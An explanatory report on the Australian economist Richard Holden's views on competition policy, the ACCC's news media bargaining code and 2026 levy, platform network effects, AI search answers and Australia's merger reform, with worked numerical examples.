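# Richard Holden on competition policy, digital platforms and AI in Australia

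## Who is Richard Holden, and how does he think about competition policy?

Richard Holden is an Australian economist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney who has written for years, for both general readers and other economists, about when governments should correct markets. Part of that question is competition policy, which covers the laws and agencies that stop firms from fixing prices, shutting out rivals or buying them up. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) does most of that work in Australia. Since 2017 it has also run several inquiries into digital platforms, which are online services, such as search engines and social networks, that connect groups such as users, advertisers and publishers. Holden has praised strong competition policy but attacked one of the ACCC's best-known proposals. Both positions come from the same way of reasoning, which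 owes much to his training.

Holden took his doctorate at Harvard and taught at the University of Chicago and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before joining UNSW, according to his UNSW staff profile, *Scientia Professor Richard Holden*. He edits the *Journal of Law and Economics*, and much of his research is in contract theory, the study of agreements between parties who know different things and have different aims. Contract theorists study, for example, what terms will get a manager to work hard or a supplier to reveal its true costs. An economist with that background tends to see a regulation as a kind of contract, and to ask what the regulator can observe and how the firm will respond.

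Holden says in the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *Featured Fellow* interview that he has written a weekly newspaper column for a decade. One series, Vital Signs, ran in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. UNSW's *Vital Signs* (2020) reprints one of its columns, on Google and the newspapers. He is now a regular columnist for the *Australian Financial Review*, a business daily. The columns are short and respond to that week's news, so the date of each statement matters.

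### Market power and the ACCC

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its prices above, or its quality below, what competition would allow. Suppose a service costs $10 to provide. With many rivals, the price ends up close to $10. A firm with no close rival can charge more, and how much more depends on how readily customers give up the service. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, η: the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by one per cent. For an unregulated monopolist with price p and cost c, the most profitable markup satisfies

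(p − c) / p = 1/η.

If η is 5, the price is $12.50. If η is 2, it is $20.

The usual objection is that some customers stop buying. At $20, someone willing to pay $15 goes without, although serving them would cost only $10, so $5 of benefit is lost. The remaining customers pay more, but the extra money goes to the firm. Whether that harms society depends on how one weighs the customers' loss against the firm's gain.

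Economists don't conclude that the law should forbid monopoly. Tirole (2014), in *Market Failures and Public Policy*, points out that antitrust doctrine allows a firm to hold a dominant position but not to extend it through mergers or abuse. A firm that won its position by inventing something needs a return on the invention. Market power also differs from concentration, the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales, because market shares are only a rough guide to how hard firms compete.

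The ACCC enforces the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. It takes firms to court, examines mergers, and holds inquiries into whole industries when the government asks. These inquiries produce advice, which the government may or may not turn into law. The first platform inquiry ran from 2017 to 2019. Former ACCC head Rod Sims recalls in the Melbourne Institute's *Three ways Australia can stop tech giants from walking away from journalism* that it recommended what became the news bargaining code, the 2021 law on payments from platforms to publishers. Another inquiry, in 2020 and 2021, examined advertising technology, the automated systems that sell and place online ads.

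The longest inquiry ran from 2020 to 2025, with a report every six months on subjects such as private messaging, app stores and general search. When the ACCC announced the tenth and last report, it said it had seen the most powerful platforms favour their own products and make it hard for customers to switch, among other conduct. It again called for a digital competition regime, a law that would set rules in advance for the largest platforms.

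### Tirole as a road map

Holden made his most general case for competition policy in 2014, on a UNSW blog, with another version in *The Australian*. The French economist Jean Tirole had just won the Nobel prize for his work on market power and regulation. Australia was in the middle of the Harper review, the economist Ian Harper's inquiry into its competition policy. Holden thought Harper should use Tirole as a guide.

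Holden compared the Hilmer report of 1993, Australia's first major review of competition policy, with the work of George Stigler, the Chicago economist who won the Nobel prize in 1982. Hilmer had taken a hard line against monopolies and anti-competitive practices, and Holden judged the results hugely beneficial to consumers. Tirole had taken Stigler's subject further by adding strategy and hidden information, and Holden argued that Harper could do the same for Hilmer. That would mean dealing with firms that know more than their regulators, markets that are hard to define, and complicated networks such as credit cards.

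Holden's main example is a power company. Competition makes little sense where one network is enough, so a regulator has to control the price, but it doesn't know the company's true costs. In 1986 Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that the regulator does best to offer the company a choice of contracts. Suppose costs could be either $80 million or $120 million a year. The regulator offers either a fixed payment of $100 million or repayment of actual costs plus a small margin. A low-cost company takes the fixed payment and keeps $20 million. A high-cost company would lose $20 million on the fixed payment, so it chooses repayment. The choice reveals which type the company is, and a company on the fixed payment keeps any further savings it makes.

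Tirole writes the general version as t = a − bC, where t is the firm's net return, a is a fixed sum, C is the firm's cost and b is the share of that cost it bears. Full repayment means b = 0, and a fixed price means b = 1. His lecture also covers the drawbacks, which Holden's short article leaves out. A fixed price gives a firm a reason to skimp on quality. The firm may also earn large profits through luck, which give it a reason to win over its regulator. Tirole advises against strong incentives where nobody can guarantee the regulator's independence.

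What Holden gave Harper was a method. He proposed no new merger test, and he named no industry that needed breaking up.

The method's first rule is to judge practices case by case. Tirole prefers this to rules that mechanically allow or ban a practice, and his example of equal access shows why. A patent holder that licenses ten manufacturers through private deals is always tempted to sell each of them a little more, which lowers the price to consumers. If a well-meaning authority requires public contracts on equal terms, it removes that temptation. The patent holder can then sell each manufacturer exactly a tenth of the monopoly quantity, and consumers pay the monopoly price.

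Platforms that serve two groups at once need different treatment again. Here Tirole changes the formula for the markup. If each additional user on one side is worth v to the other side, the platform can recover v from that other side, and the true cost of serving the user is c − v:

(p − (c − v)) / p = 1/η.

In the earlier example of a $10 service with an elasticity of 2, an ordinary monopolist charged $20. If advertisers value each additional user at $6, the true cost of serving that user is $4 and the most profitable price is $8, which is below the $10 cost of the service. Once that value reaches $10, the most profitable price for users is zero. Free newspapers charge readers nothing, as do small platforms that are just entering a market. A zero price for search therefore doesn't prove that a company is trying to drive out rivals, nor does a high price for advertising prove abuse.

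Tirole does criticise some platforms. Some booking sites and card companies forbid merchants to charge more for sales made through them, so merchants spread the fee over all their prices, and people who never use the platform help to pay it. This analysis is Tirole's. Holden's article mentions credit cards but doesn't discuss the analysis.

### Corporate power in *From Free to Fair Markets*

In 2022 Holden and Rosalind Dixon, a law professor at UNSW, made curbing market power part of a much larger programme. Their book *From Free to Fair Markets* defends liberalism after the pandemic. They would keep markets central but have the state do more to discipline and supplement them. Dixon and Holden (2022) write in their reply to reviewers, *In Defence of Fair Markets*, that a small number of firms often dominate markets. They want the state to promote competition and curb market power, make firms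 bear the social costs they cause, guarantee everyone a dignified minimum, and equalise access to goods such as education and housing.

They identify the rise of the "mega-corporation" as one of the main problems. In the review *The Problem of Central Planning*, the Indian public-finance economist Tandon (2022) reports that they are also concerned about workers. A large employer with few competitors for staff can hold down pay and dictate terms, and they give the example of clauses that bar even seasonal workers from moving to a rival. Tandon also notes their distinction between being pro-market, which means setting fair rules, and being pro-business, which means picking winners.

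Dixon and Holden's remedies are mostly moderate. According to Tandon, they discuss Australia's open banking scheme, which gives customers control over their own financial data, and favour interoperability, which lets rival services work with each other. Both make it easier for customers to leave a dominant firm without breaking it up. Dixon and Holden are warier of breaking up technology companies, because consumers could lose the low costs that come with size. In *A Comment on Democratic Liberalism*, Singh (2022), who works on law and economics, explains this caution by pointing to network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it, so a few winners tend to emerge anyway. Singh reads Dixon and Holden's book as preferring careful regulation to break-ups.

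On mergers they seem to go further. Tandon cites page 139 for the suggestion that authorities may act more aggressively to prevent large companies from merging with start-up competitors. One reason to do so is that a start-up with hardly any sales can still become an important rival in five years, and a test based on current market shares will miss it. The passage suggests a leaning towards stricter merger control, but the evidence is fairly thin because it is a reviewer's one-line paraphrase of a co-written book. Tandon mentions no threshold or legal test for this, and asks in reply at what point concentration does consumers more harm than good.

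The political scientist Sushmita Pati is more critical of the book. In Law School Policy Review's *A Critical Challenge to Liberalism* (2022), she objects that Dixon and Holden treat monopoly as an irregularity that regulation can fix, and the state as a neutral referee, when states and large firms have long been complicit. Dixon and Holden accept that crony capitalism threatens their scheme, but they answer that a bigger state sector can make things worse by creating more opportunities for corruption. That is a fair point against state ownership, but it doesn't explain how a compromised regulator would regulate well.

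### When markets fail, and when regulators do

Holden had already described his middle position in *Markets are great, except when they're not* (2019), a review of *Economics in Two Lessons* by the Australian economist John Quiggin. Holden complains that pro-market and anti-market camps leave little ground between them. Quiggin's first lesson is that market prices reflect the opportunity costs that consumers and producers face, meaning what they give up by choosing one thing over another. His second is that prices miss some of the costs to society as a whole. The textbook example is pollution, which is usually addressed with a tax. Other examples are unemployment, monopoly and the undersupply of public goods. Holden notes that monopoly increasingly does harm in the labour market as well as in product markets.

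Holden also likes Quiggin's attention to constraints, and agrees with him that rent control is typically a bad idea because it drives a wedge between what tenants would pay and what landlords would accept. He approvingly quotes Quiggin's view that the best way to help poor people is to give them money to spend as they see fit. Holden took the same approach to journalism a year later, preferring to pay directly for a social goal and leave prices alone.

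Regulators can fail as well. In 2023 Holden wrote about the accounting firm PwC for a series on regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it should police, an idea Stigler did much to develop. PwC had advised the Australian Treasury from 2013 on rules against tax avoidance by multinationals. A partner bound by confidentiality agreements passed the plans to colleagues, and PwC used them to sell 16 American technology companies advice on getting around the new rules.

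Holden was interested in the tax office, which grew suspicious in 2016 and began to receive PwC's internal emails in 2017. The Treasury still hired the same partner again in 2018. The tax office said secrecy laws restricted what it could do, and the police said they never got enough information to pursue a case. In 2020 the matter went to the Tax Practitioners Board, a small body. The tax office stopped cooperating with the board in 2021, but the board continued and announced its findings in January 2023. PwC eventually sold its government consulting business, which brought in about a fifth of its Australian revenue, for one dollar.

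Holden infers from what the tax office failed to do that the four big accounting firms had captured it, which he considers the simplest explanation. He grants that confidentiality can help the office win better settlements, but argues that it could have pursued PwC without exposing the 16 clients. He doesn't show how the firms gained their hold, though, and timidity or bureaucratic muddle would explain much of the same record.

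But in a 2020 article for ProMarket, an online magazine at the University of Chicago, Holden called the ACCC "overzealous". He thought politicians backed its plan for the news industry because they depend on the media companies that stood to gain.

In the same article, Holden sets out his test for remedies, which is that an intervention should correct the market failure in a way that "preserves as much economic value as possible". He was writing about the ACCC's draft news bargaining code, which he thought did not preserve enough value. Value here means the total benefit that buyers, sellers and everyone else get from a market, however it is divided among them. Leaving a harmful monopoly alone fails the test because the market failure remains. A remedy that drives a useful service out of the country also fails if another remedy would have worked and preserved more value. Much therefore depends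 on whether there was a market failure and on predictions of how the firm will react.

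## Why did Holden oppose making Google and Facebook pay for news?

Holden thought the ACCC had misread why newspapers were losing money, and that its remedy endangered a useful service when a simple subsidy would be enough. He made the case twice in 2020, at length in ProMarket and more briefly in a September column that UNSW reprinted. In both pieces he was criticising a draft of the law. Parliament passed a softer version in early 2021 and added a levy in August 2026, so some of his predictions can now be checked.

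### What the draft code required

Publishers and platforms would first have three months to agree on a payment. If they failed, a panel chosen by the media regulator would settle the matter by final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits a figure and the panel picks the one closer to what it considers fair. If the panel thought A$50 million was fair, it would choose an offer of A$60 million over one of A$10 million, so neither side gains by making an extreme offer.

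Google and Facebook would also have to give 28 days' notice of algorithm changes that affected publishers' traffic or rankings, and tell publishers what kinds of data they collected from people reading news. A company that broke the code could be fined up to 10 per cent of its local revenue.

The ACCC based its case on unequal bargaining power, arguing in its 2019 report that each publisher needed Google and Facebook more than either company needed any one publisher. By Holden's own figures, Google searches brought in about a third of news traffic and Facebook another sixth. Rod Sims said the imbalance in bargaining power caused the market failure and that underpayment for news was harming Australian society.

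### Where the newspapers' money went

Holden concluded that newspapers had declined while a neighbouring industry grew, and that this gave them no claim on the companies that had grown. Newspaper revenue fell from A$4.4 billion in 2002 to A$3.0 billion in 2018, according to the consulting firm AlphaBeta, and classified advertising accounts for A$1.3 billion of that A$1.4 billion drop. Most of the classified advertising went to specialist sites such as Seek for jobs and Carsales for cars, and almost none went to Google or Facebook. Search advertising grew from A$0.1 billion to A$3.6 billion over the same years, but only A$0.8 billion of that growth came from printed directories, and most of the rest was new business.

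This is a good rebuttal of the popular story that Google took the newspapers' advertising. It is a weaker rebuttal of the ACCC's complaint, which was about what platforms pay for news now, because a firm can underpay a supplier without ever having taken its customers. The figures also cannot show how much online advertising newspapers would have won if Google and Facebook had faced stronger rivals.

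Holden also argued that publishers already get a good deal from search. Google reported earning about A$10 million in 2019 from clicks on ads beside news-related queries. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated that search was worth about A$218 million a year to Australian media companies, because it sent them readers who saw ads or bought subscriptions. Holden doesn't say who commissioned the AlphaBeta or Deloitte work. It would help to know, since Google supplied the A$10 million figure and all these numbers support its case.

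Spain provides separate evidence that referrals matter. Google closed its news service there in 2014 after the country introduced a charge for links. Sandrini and Somogyi, in *News media bargaining codes* (2026), cite one study that found daily visits to Spanish news sites then fell by 8 to 14 per cent, and another that found a 10 per cent fall. These findings support Holden's view that news publishers benefit from the platforms' links, but they can't confirm the A$218 million figure.

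Holden suspected the dispute was really between publishers that charge readers and publishers that don't. News Corp and Nine charge for much of their content, and their articles tend to rank lower in search results than articles from free sites such as the Guardian, the public broadcaster ABC and The Conversation, where his own column ran. He thought a search engine designed purely for the public good might also put free articles near the top. If so, the competition regulator was proposing to penalise platforms for helping new competitors find readers.

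### Who should pay whom?

To analyse the negotiation, Holden used a standard model by the mathematician John Nash. Each party gets its outside option, which is what it would have without a deal, plus a share of whatever the deal adds:

payoff = outside option + share × (total value with a deal − both outside options).

Holden's figures can be used to work through an example, though he doesn't give one himself. Suppose the publishers bargain with Google as a single group, neither side gets anything from news searches without a deal, and they split the gains equally. The total value is A$10 million for Google plus A$218 million for the publishers, or A$228 million, so each side should end up with A$114 million. Google collects only A$10 million directly, so the publishers would have to pay it A$104 million a year.

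If the law punishes Google for refusing a deal, Google's outside option falls from zero to minus the maximum fine. That fine is A$360 million if the whole A$3.6 billion search advertising market is used as a stand-in for Google's Australian revenue. A deal then adds A$588 million, half of which is A$294 million, so Google has to pay the publishers A$76 million on top of the A$218 million they already get from search. If refusing a deal puts the entire A$3.6 billion at risk, the same calculation gives a payment of about A$1.7 billion.

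The value of news and the equal split are the same in all three cases, and only the cost of walking away changes. Holden objected that the code not only gave publishers a larger share of the gains but also changed this cost, by putting unrelated revenue at stake. He also expected a government-appointed panel to favour the publishers, because politicians had so keenly taken their side.

The A$1.7 billion figure is an extreme case. It excludes the costs Google would save by leaving, and a company that bargained in good faith and lost would owe the panel's award, which could be far smaller. But Holden's argument doesn't depend on an award that large, because a company that can't predict the award may decide that dropping news is safer.

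The ACCC replies that A$10 million badly understates what Google gains. People use Google because it answers nearly everything, so without news it would lose some of their other searches too. Suppose those other searches are worth A$V million a year to Google. With no fine, an equal split would have Google pay publishers A$(V − 208)/2 million. Google would therefore pay publishers, rather than the reverse, once those searches were worth more than A$208 million, which is less than 6 per cent of the 2018 search advertising market.

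No single publisher can bargain for any of this, because if one newspaper leaves Google, readers click on another paper's version of the story and Google loses almost nothing. Only the publishers together could withhold enough news to hurt Google much, and the code allowed them to bargain collectively.

Much depends on V, which nobody seems to have measured well. Meta, Facebook's owner, says news makes up less than 3 per cent of what people see in their feeds. Sandrini and Somogyi counter with a Swiss experiment in which news improved users' opinion of a platform's quality and trustworthiness. Neither gives a dollar figure for Australia. Holden's A$10 million is best read as a lower bound, and his argument is much weaker if the true figure is twenty or thirty times larger.

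He objected even more strongly to the 28 days' notice, which he feared would expose the core of Google's business to competitors. He had also worked with the economists Florian Ederer and Margaret Meyer on why incentive schemes sometimes work better when they are opaque. If websites know exactly what a ranking rewards, they will focus on that and neglect everything else. This is a strong argument against publishing the ranking rules, but a company can warn of a change without revealing the rule behind it. Holden acknowledged in ProMarket that much would depend on the final wording, but in the column he wrote without that caveat that the code would oblige platforms to reveal parts of their intellectual property, such as Google's search algorithm.

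### The 72-cent subsidy

Holden agreed that democracy needs good journalism and that there was a strong case for government help. He wanted the government to subsidise journalism directly. Newspapers had lost A$1.4 billion a year, which he rounded up to A$2 billion to estimate the subsidy. At the time, the government could borrow for ten years at about 0.9 per cent, so the interest would be A$18 million a year, or 72 cents per Australian.

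The arithmetic is right, but 72 cents is only one year's interest on one year's subsidy. The subsidy comes to about A$80 a head each year. If the government borrowed A$2 billion every year for ten years, it would owe A$20 billion, and the interest at the same rate would be A$180 million a year, or A$7.20 a head. At 4 per cent, the interest would be A$32 a head. In either case, the government would still have to repay the debt.

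A cheaper version of the idea is easier to defend. A subsidy of A$200 million a year, roughly what the code's first deals were worth, would cost about A$8 per person with no borrowing. Nobody would have to threaten Google or set up an arbitration panel. The harder problem is deciding which publishers get the money, and Holden set that aside after remarking that it would be a little odd for taxpayers to write cheques to Rupert Murdoch. He had just argued that politicians fear the big media companies, and those same politicians would be designing the subsidy.

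### What happened after 2021

The final code softened several of the terms Holden had attacked. It cut the notice platforms had to give of algorithm changes to 14 days and required it only for changes with significant effects. Arbitrators had to count what publishers gained from the platforms as well as what publishers gave them. The Treasurer had to consider any deals a platform had already made when deciding whether the code would bind it.

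Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and in February 2021 Facebook blocked all news there for a few days. It restored news after the government agreed to late amendments. Holden was right that the threats were serious, but neither company left. The law that passed was milder than the draft, so the outcome only partly tests his prediction.

Money then flowed from the platforms to the publishers, in the opposite direction to the payments in the A$104 million illustration. Sandrini and Somogyi report estimates of more than A$200 million in the first year, which Sims put at almost a fifth of Australian journalists' earnings. Opposition senator Henderson (2026), in *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate*, cites more than 30 agreements reportedly worth about A$250 million a year. Both totals are rough because the terms are confidential.

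Google and Facebook may have made these deals to get something valuable or to avoid arbitration. Meta's refusal to renew in 2024 suggests that Meta, at least, was paying to avoid arbitration. An unnamed source in Capital Brief's *Australian publishers on edge as Meta strikes AI news deals* valued the deals Meta dropped at A$70 million a year. Henderson says Meta broke the law, but the code binds only platforms that the Treasurer has designated, and no Treasurer had designated Meta. Google kept paying, though Capital Brief's *Google strikes cut-price deals with publishers amid regulatory delays* describes one-year renewals, some on much reduced terms.

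Holden also worried about harm to readers. Sandrini and Somogyi cite a 2023 study by the economist Marita Freimane, who collected Google News results in Australia and other English-speaking countries before and after the code. Google seemed to shift from Australian publishers towards international ones that the code didn't cover. That is a much smaller loss for readers than Holden feared, but it is a strange result for a law meant to support Australian journalism.

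### When is a threat to drop news credible?

Sandrini and Somogyi's model helps explain Meta's behaviour. In it, a platform and a news site compete for advertising, and the platform wins because it targets ads better. The news site therefore has no reason to spend on extra quality. Better news would also attract more people to the platform, so the platform may choose to pay for some of it.

In the model, the platform pays the news site α for each unit of quality, f. Quality costs the site cf²/2, where c sets how fast the cost rises, so the site chooses f = α/c. As α increases, the platform's profit first rises, because better news brings in more users, and then falls as the payments grow. In the simplest version, the profit curve is a symmetrical hump, so if the platform would voluntarily choose α = 10, its profit at α = 20 is the same as at α = 0. Above 20, it earns more by dropping news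 altogether, so its threat to do so becomes credible.

Up to that point, a government can make the platform pay as much as twice the rate it would choose and, since total payments are α²/c, as much as four times the money. Sandrini and Somogyi find that society would benefit from an even higher rate, because the platform ignores what better news is worth to everyone else. Their findings therefore support both the ACCC's claim of a market failure and Holden's warning that a demand can go too far. If a platform would pay nothing voluntarily, any compulsory payment goes too far. Meta may have been in that position in 2024. It has blocked news in Canada since 2023 over a similar law.

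### The 2026 levy

The News Bargaining Incentive, which became law on 26 August 2026, charges large search and social media companies 2.75 per cent of their Australian digital advertising revenue if that revenue exceeds A$250 million. They can reduce the charge by making deals with publishers, but they can no longer avoid paying by dropping news (Johnson Winter Slattery, *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws*, 2026). The law covers Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn (The Next Web, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, 2026).

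A company with A$1 billion in relevant revenue would owe a charge of A$27.5 million. Each dollar it pays a large publisher reduces the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar it pays a small or medium one reduces it by A$2. About A$18.3 million in deals with large publishers would therefore reduce the charge to zero. The company has to make deals with at least eight news groups, and no group can account for more than a quarter of the charge.

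Any charge that companies pay goes to publishers, mostly according to how many editorial staff they employ. In the example, the news industry gets more if the company refuses every deal (A$27.5 million) than if it makes just enough deals to avoid the charge (at most A$18.3 million). But a single publisher still can't hold out, because the company can sign with eight others and leave the fund empty. Julie Eisenberg, a media researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), concludes that the power hasn't really shifted.

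By Holden's 2020 test, the levy looks better than the draft code. The most a company can lose by refusing is known in advance, no panel has to guess the value of news, and blocking news saves no money. Paying publishers by headcount is also fairly close to the direct subsidy he wanted, except that the platforms fund it. But the levy drops any attempt to measure what a platform gains from news. The technology trade group CCIA makes that complaint in *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) and wants the United States to prepare trade measures in response. If the United States retaliated, Australian exporters in other industries could bear part of the cost. In late August it was still unclear whether the platforms would make deals or pay the levy.

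### Do AI answers change the argument?

Holden argued that search results in 2020 showed too little of a news article to replace it. When he searched for news of the death of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, he got only a line or two. He compared Google to a map that directs people to a restaurant without paying for their meal. He said "there might be a case to answer" if technology companies gave people free access to content they would otherwise have to pay for.

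An AI answer that summarises several articles comes much closer to replacing them. In a 2023 experiment that Sandrini and Somogyi cite, before such answers became common, 53 per cent of people looking for news-related information on Google didn't click through to a news site. If AI answers halved the value of referrals in the earlier illustration to A$109 million, Google would owe publishers money once news added A$99 million to the rest of its business, less than half the previous threshold. The halving is an assumption, but it shows how much of Holden's argument depends on referrals being worth A$218 million.

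Better answers on the results page could leave readers worse off. Sandrini and Somogyi find that these answers help readers at first but take business from news sites, which then invest less in reporting. In some unregulated markets, the second effect is larger. But in their model, a platform is also more willing to pay for news when its own users get more of the value without leaving. Meta fits that pattern. After abandoning its Australian deals, it signed new ones with CNN, Fox News and others, according to Capital Brief, while telling Australian publishers it would wait for the details of the levy.

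The levy covers search engines that use AI to summarise their results. It excludes stand-alone AI services that generate answers without searching the internet, according to KPMG's *Australia* (2026). Whether it covers chatbots that do search is less clear, but Johnson Winter Slattery describe an exclusion for any service that relies solely or primarily on a language model, which would probably exclude many of them too. If a reader switches from Google to such a chatbot, the levy may therefore miss the advertising revenue, even if the chatbot's answer draws on the same journalism.

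## Where does Holden stand on merger reform and on concentration in AI?

Holden appears to have published nothing on Australia's merger reform or on whether a few companies will come to dominate AI. His author page at BusinessThink, UNSW's business magazine, lists dozens of articles on interest rates, housing, tax and the pandemic, but none of the titles concerns merger reform or concentration in AI.

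Holden's one visible link to the reform is an acknowledgement in *A Giant Problem* (2019), an article by Adam Triggs and Andrew Leigh. Leigh later became the assistant minister for competition and argued publicly for the new merger law. In the article, he and Triggs argued that Australia has too little competition, and partly blamed the Chicago School, a group of economists who held that market power is usually temporary. They thanked Holden, among others, for comments on drafts, and warned readers not to assume that those they thanked agreed with everything in the article. The acknowledgement shows only that Holden commented on a draft. A year after the article, he made an argument about Google that is close to the view Triggs and Leigh were criticising.

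Holden (2025), in *The Australian Government Must Resist the Temptation to Build Sovereign Artificial Intelligence*, opposed a national attempt to compete with companies such as OpenAI and Google. The column's standfirst calls the idea "flat-out delusional". Capital Brief headlined an interview with him, from around the release of his 2024 book, *Economist Richard Holden on his AI optimism*. Neither position amounts to a view on concentration in AI, since someone can think a government-built model would waste money and still want strict rules for the companies that build the leading models.

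He did worry about dominance in digital money. In a talk reported in BusinessThink's *Digital money revolution*, he said network effects lead to winner-take-all markets, and that Facebook had come close to creating a dominant and undemocratic currency. His book, *Money in the 21st Century*, argues that governments should issue digital currencies before a private company does. Governments already issue money, so they start with an advantage that Australia doesn't have in AI.

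### How a platform becomes dominant

In October 2020, after the US Justice Department sued Google, Holden argued in *Google's market share doesn't automatically make it a monopoly* that a 92 per cent share of searches probably didn't give the company much market power. Search and social media have strong network effects, so they tend to have one large firm and a few small ones, and the large firm has to keep improving in case a small one overtakes it. Netscape had 80 per cent of the browser market in the mid-1990s but lost it to Microsoft's Internet Explorer, whose share peaked at 95 per cent and then fell to about 1 per cent.

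Netscape is an awkward example, though, because it lost to Microsoft, which already dominated operating systems. The US government sued Microsoft over how it had used that dominance. A dominant firm can lose its position quickly, but the firm that replaces it may win by using its power in a related market.

Holden's argument draws on a model that he built with the economists Robert Akerlof and Luis Rayo. Akerlof, Holden and Rayo (2018), in *Network Externalities and Market Dominance*, give an example in which a consumer buys a product if

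θ + μ + αQ − p ≥ 0.

Here θ is the consumer's own taste for the product, μ is its quality, p is its price, Q is the share of people using it, and α is the strength of the network effect.

Suppose tastes follow a standard bell curve, μ is 0, α is 4 and the price is 2. There are then three outcomes in which nobody wants to change their mind: about 3 per cent of people buy, or 50 per cent, or 97 per cent. The outcome depends on how many people used the product to begin with. If 60 per cent used it last year, more than 60 per cent will want it this year, which makes it attractive to still more people, and the share climbs to 97 per cent. If only 40 per cent used it last year, fewer than 40 per cent will want it this year, and the share eventually falls to 3 per cent.

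With these numbers, a firm that is "out" has to cut its price below about 1.63 to get in, and its share then jumps from 17 per cent to 99. Once it is "in", it can charge up to about 2.37 before its share collapses from 83 per cent to 1. A dominant position is therefore hard to win and easy to lose, as Holden told his readers about Google.

Akerlof, Holden and Rayo (2021) found that when two firms compete for a whole market, the dominant firm charges as much as it can without letting its rival take over. If the rival's product improves by $10 per customer, the leader has to cut its price by $10 and consumers gain. If the leader's own product improves by $10, it can charge $10 more and consumers gain nothing. So the leader has a reason to improve its product and the rival has none, even though consumers benefit only when the rival improves.

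Suppose a start-up with useful technology is for sale. The dominant firm will outbid the rival, because only the dominant firm can profit from the technology. Consumers then miss the price cut they would have had if the rival had bought it. Akerlof and colleagues say that buying start-ups is one way large firms become entrenched, and they call reducing entrenchment "an important policy goal". The final version appeared in *Management Science* as Akerlof, Holden and Rayo (2024). The paper is the closest Holden has come to a position on mergers, and it tends to support scrutiny of the deals that platforms most want to make.

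Regulators should not necessarily block all such purchases. Suppose the leader has 9 million customers, the rival has 1 million, and these shares stay fixed. If the leader buys an improvement worth $10 to each customer, total value rises by $90 million, all of it profit for the leader. If the rival buys it, consumers gain $100 million but the leader's profit falls by $90 million, so total value rises by only $10 million. Holden's 2020 test for remedies is based on total value, so on these figures it would favour selling to the dominant firm. That result could change if the purchase also made consumers more inclined to choose the leader by habit. In the model, such a shift raises prices and reduces both total value and consumers' share of it.

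That result also suggests that Holden worried too little about default settings in his Google column. The Justice Department alleged that Google paid Apple up to US$11 billion a year to be the default search engine on iPhones. Holden replied that users would surely remove a bad search engine. But the 2021 paper lists smartphone defaults among the influences on consumers' first impulse, and its model implies harm when that impulse moves towards the dominant firm. In August 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, and the payments for defaults were central to the case.

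### Popular platforms that harm their users

The column's other main argument was that consumers benefit enormously from technology companies. Holden cited research suggesting that Americans would want more than US$25,000 a year to give up the companies' free services. His later work gives reason to be cautious about such figures, at least for social media.

UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a study by Holden, Akerlof and DJ Thornton called *Bad Networks*. They argue that people stay on harmful platforms because being off them when everyone else is on them is even worse. Suppose being on Instagram is worth −10 to a teenager, being the only one of her friends off it is worth −30, and a world without it is worth 0. She would want a payment of 20 to leave, but that is not proof that she values the service, because she and her friends would all be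 better off if Instagram closed. Search is different, because few people use Google just to keep up with their friends.

In BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)*, Holden suggests taxes on usage or on harmful algorithms. The study also considers a tax high enough to make the network collapse, or an outright ban, because a small tax may not persuade anyone to leave first. By 2026, then, Holden was open to much harsher measures against platforms than those he had attacked in 2020. His reason was harm to users, which another platform like Instagram wouldn't obviously reduce.

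### What changed in merger law

Until the end of 2025, companies didn't have to tell the ACCC about a merger. To stop one, the regulator had to persuade the Federal Court that the deal was likely to lessen competition substantially, according to the ACCC's *Protecting and promoting competition in Australia*. Leigh wrote in the Australian Treasury's *How monopolies hurt economy* that the ACCC reviewed about 300 of Australia's roughly 1,400 mergers a year.

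Parliament passed the new law in late 2024. Companies could use the new system voluntarily from July 2025, and it became compulsory on 1 January 2026. A deal above the thresholds can't go ahead until the ACCC clears it. At the start, companies had to notify a deal in either of two situations:

| Australian turnover | Size of the target or deal |
|---|---|
| Buyer and target together: A$200 million or more | Target's Australian turnover of A$50 million or more, or a global deal value of A$250 million or more |
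| Buyer: A$500 million or more | Target's Australian turnover of A$10 million or more |

The law also deals with companies that buy up an industry one small firm at a time, by adding together a buyer's purchases of similar businesses over three years. A clinic chain with A$600 million in turnover could buy three clinics with A$3 million each without notifying anyone, but the fourth would take the total to A$12 million and require clearance.

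The A$250 million deal-value threshold matters most for technology because it can cover the purchase of an expensive start-up that has hardly any sales. It may miss deals that aren't structured as takeovers, such as Microsoft's 2024 deal with the AI start-up Inflection, in which it hired most of the staff and paid to license the models without buying the company.

Under the new law, entrenching substantial market power also counts as a way of lessening competition. This is very close to the concern in Holden's research, although there is no evidence that the drafters drew on his work.

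The government's April 2024 plan, as The New Daily (2024) described it, allowed 30 working days for an ordinary review and up to 90 more for a difficult one. Companies could challenge a decision before a tribunal that included a judge, an economist and a business leader. The plan put fees at A$50,000 to A$100,000, but under the final scale, an in-depth review of the largest deals costs more than A$1 million.

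### Did Australia need the reform?

Part of the case for reform is that whether a merger harms competition is an economic judgement, which the ACCC is better placed than a court to make first. The Conversation's *Tougher merger laws will boost competition and improve performance and productivity* compares the old system to making the medicines regulator go to court every time it wanted to keep a drug off the market. Leigh added in the Australian Financial Review's *Labor's making merger law fit for a modern economy* (2024) that Australia was unusual in not requiring merger notification.

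The rest of the case is about market power. Treasury research found that Australian firms' average markups had risen since the mid-2000s, and the government linked weaker competition to slower productivity growth. Rod Sims, then head of the ACCC, was especially worried about technology. He said in a 2021 speech that platforms were probably buying young rivals to protect lasting market power, according to a summary in King & Wood Mallesons' *ACCC merger reform proposals*.

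Critics doubted both the diagnosis and the need for a new law. The Grattan Institute, a think tank, wrote in the Australian Financial Review in December 2017 that profit rates had hardly changed in 25 years, and that less than a fifth of the economy was both highly concentrated and sheltered from trade. Cao, King and Samuel (2022) reviewed past merger cases in *Contested Mergers and the ACCC'S Proposed Merger Reforms* and concluded that the ACCC had caused its own problems by relying on theories without enough evidence. Their criticism carries some weight because Graeme Samuel used to run the ACCC and Stephen King was one of its commissioners.

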